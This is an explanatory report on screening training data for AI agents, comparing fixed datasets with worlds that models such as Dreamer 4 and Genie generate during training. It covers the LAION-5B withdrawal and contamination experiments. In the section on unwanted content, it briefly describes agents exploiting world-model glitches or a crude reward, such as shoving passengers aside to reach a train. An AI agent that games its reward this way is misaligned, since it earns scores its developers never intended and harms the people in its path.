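# Screening fixed training data and screening worlds generated during an agent's training

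## Recorded data and generated worlds as sources of training experience

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Agents learn to choose well from experience, which in this field means long sequences of observations, actions and rewards (numbers that score how well each step went). Experience can come from a fixed dataset that is complete before training begins, such as a few thousand hours of recorded video-game play. It can also come from a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next, given an action and what has happened so far. An agent can act inside a world model much as it would inside a game, and the network generates each new moment as the agent acts.

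Screening means testing experience so that developers can keep an agent from learning from unwanted parts. The screen is usually a classifier, and its decision on one item is called a verdict. With a fixed dataset, developers can screen every item before training starts and take as long as they like. They can't do this with a world model, because it generates most of the experience during training, in response to an agent that is itself changing (online generation). Researchers accept this limitation because practice inside a world model can replace practice in places where mistakes have consequences. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that letting a half-trained agent act in the physical world is often unsafe.

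Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks, place them and craft tools, helps explain a few more terms. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. Given a view of a tree, it assigns a probability to each key press and mouse movement, and the agent samples one. A latent state is the list of numbers in which a world model represents a moment. In Dreamer 4, a system described below, about 8,200 numbers represent a frame whose pixels would need nearly 700,000. The decoder is the part of the world model that turns a latent state back into an image. A rollout is one generated sequence of states, actions and rewards. An imagined rollout is one that the world model produces without contact with the real game. A rollout's starting context is the recorded frames, image or text from which it begins.

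### DreamerV3: everything learns at once

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied one learning algorithm, DreamerV3, to more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. It has three networks: a world model, a policy (which the paper calls the actor) and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The training loop runs like this:

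1. The current policy plays the real game. Each step goes into a replay buffer, a store with room for five million steps.
2. The world model trains on batches of 16 recorded sequences, each 64 steps long. An encoder turns every image into a latent state, while another part of the network has to guess the same latent state from the past alone, without the image. Training narrows the gap between the two. Further parts learn to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode goes on, and to redraw the image.
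3. The world model takes the latent state of a replayed moment as its starting point. The policy picks an action, the world model supplies the next latent state and a predicted reward, the policy picks again, and so on for 15 steps.
4. The critic and the policy learn from these imagined rollouts.
5. The changed policy goes back to playing, and its new games enter the buffer.

All five steps overlap, since the three networks train side by side while the agent plays. (The paper's list of settings gives the 15 steps. Its main text gives 16, probably because it counts the starting state.)

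Fifteen steps is very little. DreamerV3 acts 20 times a second in Minecraft, so one rollout there covers three quarters of a second of play. The critic makes up for this. For each imagined state, training computes a target called the λ-return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended, and γ = 0.997 slightly discounts later rewards. The weight λ = 0.95 sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. At the last step, the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely to repeat those whose return fell short.

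In this scheme, the policy learns only from sequences that the world model predicted. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on replayed steps, with less weight. The rollouts consist only of latent states. The decoder helps train the world model in step 2 but isn't used in step 3, so there are no images to inspect unless a developer takes the extra step of generating them.

In the Minecraft runs, each agent played 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second, in nine days on one graphics processor. For every step played, training revisited 32 recorded steps and started imagined rollouts from them, so imagined states outnumbered played ones several times over. All ten agents found a diamond at some point, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, but even at the end of training only 0.4% of episodes included one.

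### Dreamer 4 and the word "offline"

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in September 2025, separates the stages that DreamerV3 runs together. Its data is 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid contractors played for an earlier OpenAI project, recorded as video at 20 frames a second along with every key press and mouse movement. The researchers held back a tenth for evaluation, which leaves a large but fixed set of roughly 165 million frames for training.

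In the pretraining phase, one network learns to compress the video into latent states and reconstruct it, and a larger one learns to predict the next latent state from the preceding ones and the player's actions. The larger network starts each new state as random noise and removes the noise in four passes. In the finetuning phase, the same network learns to predict what the contractors did and what reward followed on each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. Predicting the contractors' actions amounts to copying them, so this phase produces a usable policy made wholly from recorded data. In the last phase, imagination training, the world model stays frozen. Rollouts begin from contexts in the recorded dataset, one rollout per context. From then on, the policy chooses the actions, the world model generates what follows, and a learned reward predictor assigns the rewards.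 The paper gives no length for these rollouts.

Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4 an offline method, which is correct by the usual definition because the agent never interacts with the real game while it learns. But the policy also learns from experience that isn't in the dataset, so checking the dataset doesn't cover everything the agent learned from. Only the starting contexts of the imagined rollouts are recorded. Every later frame is new, and so are the actions, which may be ones that no contractor took in that situation.

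The generated part does real work, too. The researchers tested the policy before and after imagination training, each time on 1,000 hour-long episodes in the actual game:

| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
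| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The easy items hardly move, and one or two slip slightly. The hard ones improve a good deal. Both policies learned from the same recordings and share a world model, so the gain in the lower rows comes from experience that was in nobody's dataset. (Seven diamonds in a thousand episodes is a small number, and the iron pickaxe is the firmer evidence.)

Two design choices constrain the imagined experience. Training penalises the policy for drifting far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the contractors, so it tends to stay near behaviour in the recordings. The learning rule also uses only whether an imagined state turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. A single absurdly large reward therefore changes the policy at that state no more than a modest one would, though the part of the network that estimates future reward does learn from the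 size and could pass the error along. These choices narrow what the policy is likely to do in imagination, but they don't screen the experience, and nobody inspects what the world model generates.

### Genie 3, Genie 4 and SIMA 2

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game. The interactive world models in Google DeepMind's Genie series take a description or picture of almost any place and generate images of it frame by frame, in response to a user's or agent's actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced the third version in *Genie 3* (August 2025). It runs in real time at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution, and its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. The model stores no map of the place and generates each frame from the description, the user's actions and the earlier frames. Users can also type in events during a session, such as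 a change of weather or a new character, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter proposed as a way to give agents practice with the unexpected.

Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The model adds sound, including spoken dialogue, and lets users edit the world more freely by text during a session. It is less clear how long its worlds stay consistent. The Indian Express reported up to two minutes, double the earlier model's limit, while Google DeepMind promises "a few minutes" of continuous interaction in its overview, *Genie 4*, and warns that details drift as a session lengthens or edits accumulate. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, the company gave no resolution, frame rate or maximum session length, so any calculation about frames has to use the figures for Genie 3.

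Google's *Genie 4 is now available* describes the later, wider release to subscribers, who can type a new prompt while they move through a world. Genie 3 sessions in this release run for up to three minutes instead of one. A model from Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, can also watch the session and trigger events in the world by itself. Google says that inputs and outputs go through safety screening. Live edits make it harder to vet a world by reading its opening prompt, because that prompt no longer determines what the world will contain two minutes later.

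DeepMind mostly describes training agents in these worlds as a future use. In August 2025 the Genie 3 team placed an agent called SIMA in generated worlds and gave it goals, to test whether such worlds would suit future agent training. In 2026 Google DeepMind still lists worlds where agents like SIMA "can learn new skills" among the future applications of Genie 4.

The exception is SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, seeing only the screen and acting through keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It is built on a small Gemini model, and most of its training data by volume is human play recorded in research environments and commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. The team then added a self-improvement process in which one model sets tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts, so the agent can learn new skills without human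 demonstrations. They also ran this process in urban scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested the improved agent in natural ones. This is a published demonstration of an agent learning inside a general interactive world model, though SIMA 2 learned mainly from human play. For screening, the new feature is that little in the loop is hand-built. Programmers write the rules of a commercial game and artists draw its scenery, whereas learned models supplied the scenery, physics, tasks and scores in the Genie 3 runs.

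In a later experiment with Genie 4 and robots, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, writes a plan for a task with many steps, and Genie 4 receives those steps as text captions while it renders the simulation. The Indian Express describes the purpose as testing robot scenarios before they happen in the real world, which is not training. The arrangement still differs from Genie 3 with SIMA, where the world model received the agent's actions but no information about its goal. A simulator that receives the plan might be biased toward showing it succeed. Whether Genie 4 has this bias is an open question, but Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to guard against the general problem. In Dreamer 4, the current task cannot directly influence the world model's predictions, and the world model learns from a plain sample of the recordings, without the extra share of successful play that the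 policy gets, "to avoid optimistic generations".

A generated world can consist entirely of text, with a language model serving as the agent's environment. The agent issues a command, such as a search of a customer database, and the model writes a plausible reply, though there is no real database. Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning on such simulated replies in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. Text is easier to screen than latent states because each item can be read directly. The model still writes the replies one at a time, each in response to the agent's latest command.

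### What a screen may be looking for

The word "unwanted" covers three rather different things, and a test that finds one of them may be useless for the others.

The most familiar target of screening is content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children or instructions for building a weapon. A classifier can often recognise it from a single frame or passage, and it would be unacceptable even if no agent ever learned from it. The boundary is less clear in agent training. A rescue robot, for example, has to practise around fires and injured people, and a screen that removed every accident would remove some of its most useful training.

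False physics is harder to see, because an imagined world may look ordinary in each frame and still break its own rules from one frame to the next. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 small tasks inside several Minecraft world models. In Oasis, an earlier model from another developer, the player could place a few blocks of a wall, and then large structures appeared that the player hadn't built. The player could complete 5 of the 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4, though items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time in Dreamer 4 too. A policy that learns from reward can exploit such errors. If starting a wall reliably produces a finished one, the policy does best by just starting walls, a habit that is worthless in the real game. TechRadar's opinion piece *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes the same complaint about generated worlds in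 general, that an agent trained on wrong physics may excel at problems that exist only in the simulation.

A glitch in a fixed dataset stays equally common throughout training. In a generated world, the policy returns to whatever earns reward, so a glitch that increases reward may start out rare and become widespread. An early check on a small sample is therefore less reassuring than it looks, but a later check is more likely to find the glitch.

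The remaining kind is a situation that rewards behaviour the developers do not want, even if nothing in the scene is offensive or physically wrong. For example, a task might require the agent to reach a train, with a reward model that scores only whether it got there. An agent that shoves passengers aside then earns the same score as one that walks around them, and earns it sooner. To catch this, a screen needs the actions and rewards as well as the images, and some account of what the developers want. Learned reward predictors can also be wrong in simpler ways. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's newly initialised networks could predict large rewards for no reason, which delayed learning, and they fixed this by making the predictions start at zero. We can infer little from this fix about errors that appear later in training.

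### Coverage, catch rate and latency

Three quantities describe how well a screen works. Coverage is the share of an agent's training experience that the screen inspects. Catch rate is the share of inspected unwanted items that the screen flags. Latency is the time from an item's creation to the screen's verdict on it.

Suppose a training run produces 10,000 rollouts, 200 of them unwanted. The screen inspects a random sample of 2,500, so coverage is 25%, and about 50 of the unwanted rollouts should be in the sample. If the screen flags 40 of those, its catch rate is 80%, but the other 160 unwanted rollouts have gone into the agent's training. For a random sample, the share of unwanted rollouts found is coverage times catch rate, here 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 25%.

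The same screen also raises false alarms by flagging acceptable items. If it flags 2% of the 2,450 acceptable rollouts in the sample, it raises 49 false alarms, more than its 40 correct flags. False alarms normally outnumber correct flags because unwanted items are rare in most training data, so someone has to decide whether to discard the flagged items, including the acceptable ones, or check them again.

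If each verdict takes two seconds, the delay hardly matters for a fixed dataset, because the items stay in storage until the verdicts arrive. In a world that runs at Genie 3's 24 frames a second, 48 more frames reach the agent during that delay. If all of them are harmful, the exposure (the number of harmful frames released before the screen acts) is at least 48.

Coverage percentages also depend on whether one counts sessions or frames. A screen that samples one frame per second in every Genie 3 session covers 100% of the sessions but about 4% of the frames. That may be enough to catch a harmful image that stays in view for ten seconds, but it would probably miss an object that vanishes for a quarter of a second and comes back as something else.

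## Screening a fixed dataset before training begins

With a fixed dataset, coverage can reach 100%, so unwanted material gets through only if the classifier misses it or nobody thought to look for it. The procedure usually runs like this:

1. The developers write a content policy, a document that defines what counts as unwanted. (It has nothing to do with an agent's policy.)
2. They run a classifier over every item. Most classifiers return a score, such as 0.97, instead of a plain yes or no.
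3. They set a threshold, and the screen flags every item that scores above it. A lower threshold raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms.
4. People check a sample of flagged and unflagged items, to estimate how often the classifier errs in each direction.
5. The developers delete the flagged items or relabel them. A relabelled item stays in the dataset with a tag, so a later stage of training can leave it out.
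6. When the content policy changes or a better classifier comes out, the developers repeat the process on the same data.

Running the classifier takes relatively little computing. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, classified 7.94 million still images with LlavaGuard, a model that judges images against nine categories of harm, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. This took about 370 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), or a sixth of a second per image. At that speed, the Minecraft recordings used for Dreamer 4, about 183 million frames including the tenth held back for evaluation, would take about 8,500 GPU-hours, or under six days on 64 processors. Classifying one frame per second of video would take only about 430 GPU-hours but would miss most brief glitches.

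Checking by hand is harder to do well, because unwanted items are rare. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's rules, and another settled their disagreements. Only 2.7% of 1,000 posts drawn at random were unsafe, and about 27 unsafe posts are too few to measure precisely what share of unsafe items a classifier catches. The researchers also picked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation system had left alone but that closely resembled posts it had flagged, and 34.6% of these were unsafe. Checking items similar to flagged ones is therefore a good way to find what a classifier misses, although developers can't use such a sample to estimate how much it misses overall.

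Because screening happens before training begins, no agent has to wait for a verdict, and developers can use a slow classifier, compare the results of several, or send hard cases to people. The files don't change between passes, so another team with the same classifier and threshold should get the same verdicts and can dispute them item by item. In a generated world, a new run with the same agent produces different frames, so nobody can repeat the check unless the developers stored the first run.

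### What developers filter out of video for world models

NVIDIA develops Cosmos, a family of world models for training robots and self-driving cars. Its first report on Cosmos, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), describes how it filtered the training video. NVIDIA removed clips in which nothing moves or the camera jerks about, the 15% of clips with the lowest quality scores, and clips with text added in editing (street signs could stay). It also removed whole types of video, including animation and video games, because they could teach the model unrealistic motion.

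NVIDIA had no labelled examples for sorting video clips by type. Its engineers showed a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) eight frames from each clip in a training set, asked it to pick the best category, and trained a small, fast classifier on the answers. This saves a lot of human labelling, but the small classifier also learns the larger model's mistakes.

What a dataset excludes depends on its purpose, as the ban on games shows. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), on a later Cosmos model, NVIDIA sorted clips into 26 types and again left out games and cartoons as physically unrealistic. For *Matrix-Game* (2025), a world model for Minecraft, researchers started with about 6,000 hours of Minecraft footage, filtered it for picture quality, and removed menus, subtitles and faces.

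NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a larger version of the procedure. The company started with 3 billion raw videos and kept 347.7 million clips for the main training stage. The ratio of these figures isn't a pass rate, because a long video can yield several clips. In-house models gave the clips three quality scores and checked them for about 100 faults. NVIDIA rejected clips with serious faults, such as a split screen or a rotated picture, and kept but tagged those with minor faults, such as motion blur. For the next stage, it applied stricter cut-offs to the same pool.

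Nearly all of this concerns picture quality. NVIDIA tags still images that contain adult content and discards them, but it lists no such tag for video. It may have screened the video for harm at another point, such as when it chose its sources. NVIDIA deliberately included some accidents in the data. The part of Cosmos 3 that answers questions about images and video was trained on more than 24,000 dashcam videos with events such as collisions, near-collisions and hard braking. NVIDIA also kept failed robot attempts alongside successful ones, so that the training data would include examples of what happens when an action goes wrong.

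NVIDIA had a language model score each training example in the same question-answering part from 1 to 5 on whether the answer stuck to what the image showed, whether it was complete and whether it was correct. An example was kept only if all three scores reached the threshold. A threshold of 2 kept 78% of the examples, while a threshold of 5 kept only 46%. Stricter thresholds removed the largest share from examples about locating an object from a description, so they also changed the mixture of skills in the dataset. NVIDIA used 2 for the broad first stage of training and 5 for fine-tuning, where reliable answers mattered more than variety.

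Examples of screening for harm are easier to find for text data. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates the web so that agents can practise browsing. Its developers discarded websites with banned keywords related to pornography, gambling, violence and other topics, which removed about 15% of the sites they could reach. A language model then scored the rest, and the developers dropped any that broke safety rules. They screened the recorded browsing sessions with fixed rules such as keywords, because a language model's judgements might have biased the data toward its own tendencies. Keyword rules are crude and easy to evade, but anyone can reproduce their results exactly.

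### LAION-5B: release, withdrawal and reissue

The screening of LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, had a serious failure. LAION, a non-profit organisation, assembled the dataset from Common Crawl, a public index of the web. Each of its 5.85 billion entries paired a caption with a link to an image, so anyone who trained on it had to download the images themselves. Before release, LAION ran filters for illegal content. It also trained a classifier for adult content, whose scores let users extract a cleaner subset. LAION warned at the time that harmful images might remain even in that subset.

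In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* named Stable Diffusion among the generators trained on the data. On 19 December, LAION (2023) announced that it was taking its datasets offline.

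LAION (2024) later described the repair. Thiel had found 1,008 links that he judged live and likely to lead to such material. To find the rest without opening any suspect images, LAION compared hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that are the same for identical files. It had computed a hash for each image in early 2023 to guard against anyone swapping in false images. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the Internet Watch Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The lists presumably overlap, because LAION gives the total as 2,236, about one entry in 2.6 million.

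The adult-content classifier had scored most of these images above 0.99. LAION puts the lowest score at 0.95, although its log of the work lists 92 images below that. The classifier had therefore recognized nearly all of the images as adult content, but it could not separate illegal images from the far more numerous lawful adult ones. LAION had left high-scoring entries in the dataset for users to filter.

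On 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal, LAION released a corrected set of about 5.5 billion entries in two versions, both without the matched links. From the "research" version, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. For the "research-safe" version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most adult content, which removed 176 million entries, or 3% of the original. Both numbers are far larger than the 2,236 known bad links. Many of the removed entries were surely lawful, but LAION could do without them in a dataset this large.

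The hashes LAION used identify only exact copies of images that somebody has already reported, and resizing or recompressing an image usually changes its hash. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands, but it is an upper bound only on what the partner organisations had catalogued by July 2024. LAION also suspects that more than half of the 2,236 links no longer worked. It concluded that the best current classifiers are not reliable enough alone and that developers should use them together with expert hash lists.

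Reissuing a dataset also leaves old copies in circulation. LAION asked users to delete theirs, or to compare them with the new version and remove any entries missing from it. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal. Reissuing the dataset doesn't change models already trained on the old version, and removing the effect of data from a trained agent is a separate problem.

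### Moving a classifier from one content policy to another

Repeating the process under a new content policy is easy only if a classifier can follow that policy. Classifiers already disagree a great deal about what is unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them over the same 7.94 million images, most of which came from other image generators. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, ShieldGemma 1.7%, the Stable Diffusion safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. On 1.5 million real photographs the range was narrower, from 0.9% to 3.4%. A reported unsafe rate of 0% therefore depends on which classifier measured it.

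Majumdar and colleagues tested whether new instructions could fix the problem. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout that Meta trained further to recognise a fixed list of harms. The researchers had it judge the Bluesky posts by its own list, then by Bluesky's complete rules, and compared it with the original Llama 4 Scout. They did the same with Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept whatever policy its users supply, and Mistral, the general model behind it. These are the results on the 1,000 random posts:

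| Model and rules | Posts flagged | Flags that were correct | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own list | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's rules | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's rules | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 0.35 |

F1 combines the share of flags that were correct with the catch rate, and it is low if either one is low. Some of Llama Guard's poor score under its own list comes from applying rules that Bluesky doesn't have. But it still scored well below Llama 4 Scout when both used Bluesky's rules, which suggests that training on a fixed list made it harder to adapt to other rules. Shieldstral caught nearly everything by flagging a third of all posts, so using it to filter training data would discard a lot of good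 material.

The random posts included fewer than 30 unsafe ones, so the exact figures are unreliable. The pattern for Llama Guard held on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, where it scored 0.73 with Bluesky's rules, compared with 0.92 for Llama 4 Scout. Shieldstral did as well as Mistral on the flagged posts but had trouble with ordinary ones. The test used social media posts with text and images but no video, and the researchers who labelled them were not professional moderators. The results are still evidence against assuming that a new prompt will make a ready-made safety classifier enforce new rules.

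General models did better when the researchers gave them detailed rules instead of a list of labels, mainly because they flagged fewer harmless posts. The best, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60. It caught two thirds of the unsafe posts, and a little over half of its flags were correct. Detailed rules also take longer to process. Gemma 4, an open model that did nearly as well, screened about 49 posts a minute in the researchers' setup. At that pace, one such setup would need about four months to screen one frame per second of the Minecraft recordings, though developers can split the work among many machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that whether a piece of data is harmful often depends on its context, so some cases will have no single answer even with a good model and good rules.

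### What a clean dataset changes in the trained model

Removing unsafe items from the training data doesn't guarantee that the finished model will stop producing them. Friedrich and colleagues trained a text-to-image generator seven times, for 100,000 steps each time, and changed only the training images. LlavaGuard had flagged about 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers left these in, took them all out, or repeated them until they made up 5% or 9.6% of the set. They also built smaller sets. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which ask for unsafe content, and LlavaGuard judged the results. The last column shows the rate after a further round of training, described below.

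| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs | After fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

More unsafe training images meant more unsafe outputs, but the effect flattened out quickly. The researchers fitted this curve:

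q = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

Here p is the percentage of unsafe training images and q is the percentage of unsafe outputs. With no unsafe images, the fraction is zero and q is 16.6%. At p = 1.2, the value for the unfiltered dataset, the fraction is one half, so the unsafe images in that dataset already had half of their possible effect on q. However large p grows, q never exceeds about 27%.

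The curve can also show what an imperfect filter achieves. A classifier that catches 80% of the unsafe images in a set with 1.2% leaves about 0.24%. The curve then gives 18.0% unsafe outputs, down from 21.9%, which is nearly three quarters of the improvement that a perfect filter would bring. (The curve runs at least a point high in this range, since the measured rate at 1.2% was 20.6%, so the calculation is rough.)

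The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images in a training set of 7.94 million, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a set of 1 million, 26.2% were. A set of 1 million with the full set's 1.2% share of unsafe images led to a rate close to the full set's. In a separate run with 0.6% unsafe images, the researchers doubled the length of training, so the model saw each unsafe image twice as often, and the rate of unsafe outputs barely changed. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

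All of the increase came from the adversarial prompts. Harmless prompts produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the training data, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. With adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the clean model to 29.2% for the most contaminated one.

A model trained only on images that had passed LlavaGuard's filter still produced unsafe images in one case out of six. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers kept only those that all four classifiers labeled safe, discarding another 14.7% of the filtered set, and trained again. The rate fell only to 13.6%. The use of mostly synthetic training images did not explain the result either, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs did worse, at 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, with one trained to suppress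 unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator probably assembles unsafe images from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid could draw a stabbing it has never seen. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out others and did not observe the assembly. Some knowledge of unsafe images could also have come from DINOv2, an image-recognition network trained on other data, which they used in their training method.

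The gain from the stricter filter is also less certain than it looks. Across five random seeds, the clean model's average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a three-point difference between two training runs could be partly luck. The difference between the clean and unfiltered datasets is more certain, because the averages over those five seeds were 17.7% for the clean dataset and 21.8% for the unfiltered one, and the ranges of uncertainty did not overlap.

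The effect of unsafe training images varied by category of harm. Weapons made up 37.5% of these images, yet unsafe outputs in that category rose by less than a point between the cleanest and the most contaminated model. Nudity made up 27.9%, and unsafe outputs in that category rose by 2.4 points. Hate and self-harm outputs showed no consistent link to the amount of unsafe training data. It therefore makes sense to filter by category, with most effort on content that a model can generate only if its training data includes examples.

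Further training can undo part of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers called safe. The clean model's rate rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. That was still the lowest of the seven, but the gap between it and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things. World models get such extra training too. For example, NVIDIA finishes training some versions of Cosmos 3 on small sets of carefully chosen video.

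These experiments used still images and one family of generator, and relied entirely on automatic classifiers to judge the results. Nine in ten prompts were adversarial, which is far from ordinary use. The closest video counterpart is a pilot study in *Game2World Engine* (2026), which measures picture quality. The researchers took 5,442 gameplay clips without menus or overlays, made a second copy with interface elements pasted on, and used the two sets as training data for a text-to-video model. The clean clips gave better results. *No Safe Dose* used the same controlled design, and a developer could repeat the pilot study with violent or sexual footage in place of interface elements.

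The test would need one more change for a world model used to train agents. In *No Safe Dose*, prompts steer the generator, whereas in agent training the policy's actions do much of the steering. A policy that has no reason to seek out harmful scenes may resemble the harmless prompts, for which contamination made no difference. If harmful scenes bring reward, the policy will keep seeking them out and may resemble the adversarial prompts more closely. Testing this would require training agents inside world models that differ only in how contaminated their training data was.

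## Screening prompts and starting images

Developers can check three things before a world model generates its first frame: the text prompt (if the model takes one), the starting image or recorded context, and the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training (about two billion in Dreamer 4). Checks on prompts and images can cover every item, but they reveal much less about the world the model then generates.

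### Text prompts

A prompt filter reads a request and decides whether the generator runs. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested such a filter, along with several other safety checks, on a generator that turns text prompts into five-second videos. As the filter, they used a language model that can also take in video, and asked it whether to refuse each request. It blocked 366 of 374 prompts that explicitly asked for harmful content and none of 225 benign ones, taking about 0.04 seconds per prompt. An automatic harm detector, which combines image classifiers with a video language model, found no harm in the videos generated from the other eight harmful prompts.

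That is close to a perfect score, though a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of benign prompts would still have about a one in ten chance of letting all 225 through. The filter is fast enough to screen every prompt, since at 0.04 seconds each a million prompts take about 11 hours. But it only helps if someone installs it, and Cao and colleagues found no mention of a safety check in the 71 code, configuration and documentation files released with their generator.

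The 374 prompts asked openly for pornography, gore and other unsafe scenes, so they are the easy ones for a filter to catch. The researchers also wrote 509 requests that never name any harm, and generated a video for every one, including those the filter would have blocked. The last row of the table gives the benign prompts for comparison.

| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked by the filter | Harmful videos |
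|---|---|---|---|
| Implies something unsafe without naming it | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Combines details that are harmless separately | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Opens calmly and announces an unspecified change | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Plainly benign, in a risky setting | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Ordinary benign footage | 225 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

One request in the second row describes a butcher's shop in summer after three days without power. The risky settings in the fourth row are an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse line filmed for a report on the food industry, and a life-drawing class. None of those 130 requests asks for harmful content, yet nearly a quarter of the videos contained some. Cao and colleagues attribute the 2.7% for ordinary footage to their detector's errors, so such errors explain little of the difference between the two rows.

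The filter was also bad at identifying requests that would produce harmful videos. In the risky settings it blocked 27 of the 130 requests, and 31 of the videos were harmful. If all 27 blocked requests were among those 31, the filter would still have missed four harmful videos. If the two groups hardly overlapped, it refused about two dozen acceptable requests and missed most of the harmful ones. Its decisions also depended on phrasing. Among requests that implied something unsafe, it blocked 64% of those that began with a short description of an ordinary place and 24% of those that did not.

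How serious the 23.8% figure is depends on the content policy. Life-drawing classes usually have a nude model, and the harm detector includes two classifiers for sexual content, so some of the flagged videos may have shown what the user reasonably asked for. The sample is also small, and the researchers' uncertainty range is 17% to 32%.

For agent training, the row for risky settings is still the most informative one in the table. Developers write the prompts for training worlds, or have a language model write them, and they have no reason to ask for gore. They do have reasons to ask for building sites, kitchens and hospital wards, because agents need practice there. A prompt filter has little to go on in such cases. It can reject the whole setting, which costs useful training, or accept it without knowing what the generator will add. (The experiment had no agent in it. An agent that moves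 around and touches things could make harm more or less common than it is in a video that plays by itself.)

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It labels each prompt by whether it is malicious, and each pairing of a prompt with a model by whether the response complies with a malicious intent. The same prompt can lead to a harmful response from one model and a harmless one from another. Developers therefore can't tell from a prompt alone how a particular model will respond, and if they replace their world model with a newer version, they can't assume that an approved list of prompts will lead to the same worlds.

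### Starting images and recorded contexts

A starting image is a single picture, so the classifiers described in the previous section apply to it directly. Hash lists of known illegal images help with uploaded photographs but not with pictures that another model has just generated. The release of Genie 4 makes generated starting images more likely, because Google added an assistant that turns a conversation into the opening visuals of a world. Google also added a public gallery where users can remix each other's worlds by changing their structure, soundtrack or rules. Each remix needs its own check because approval of the original doesn't cover the new rules or layout.

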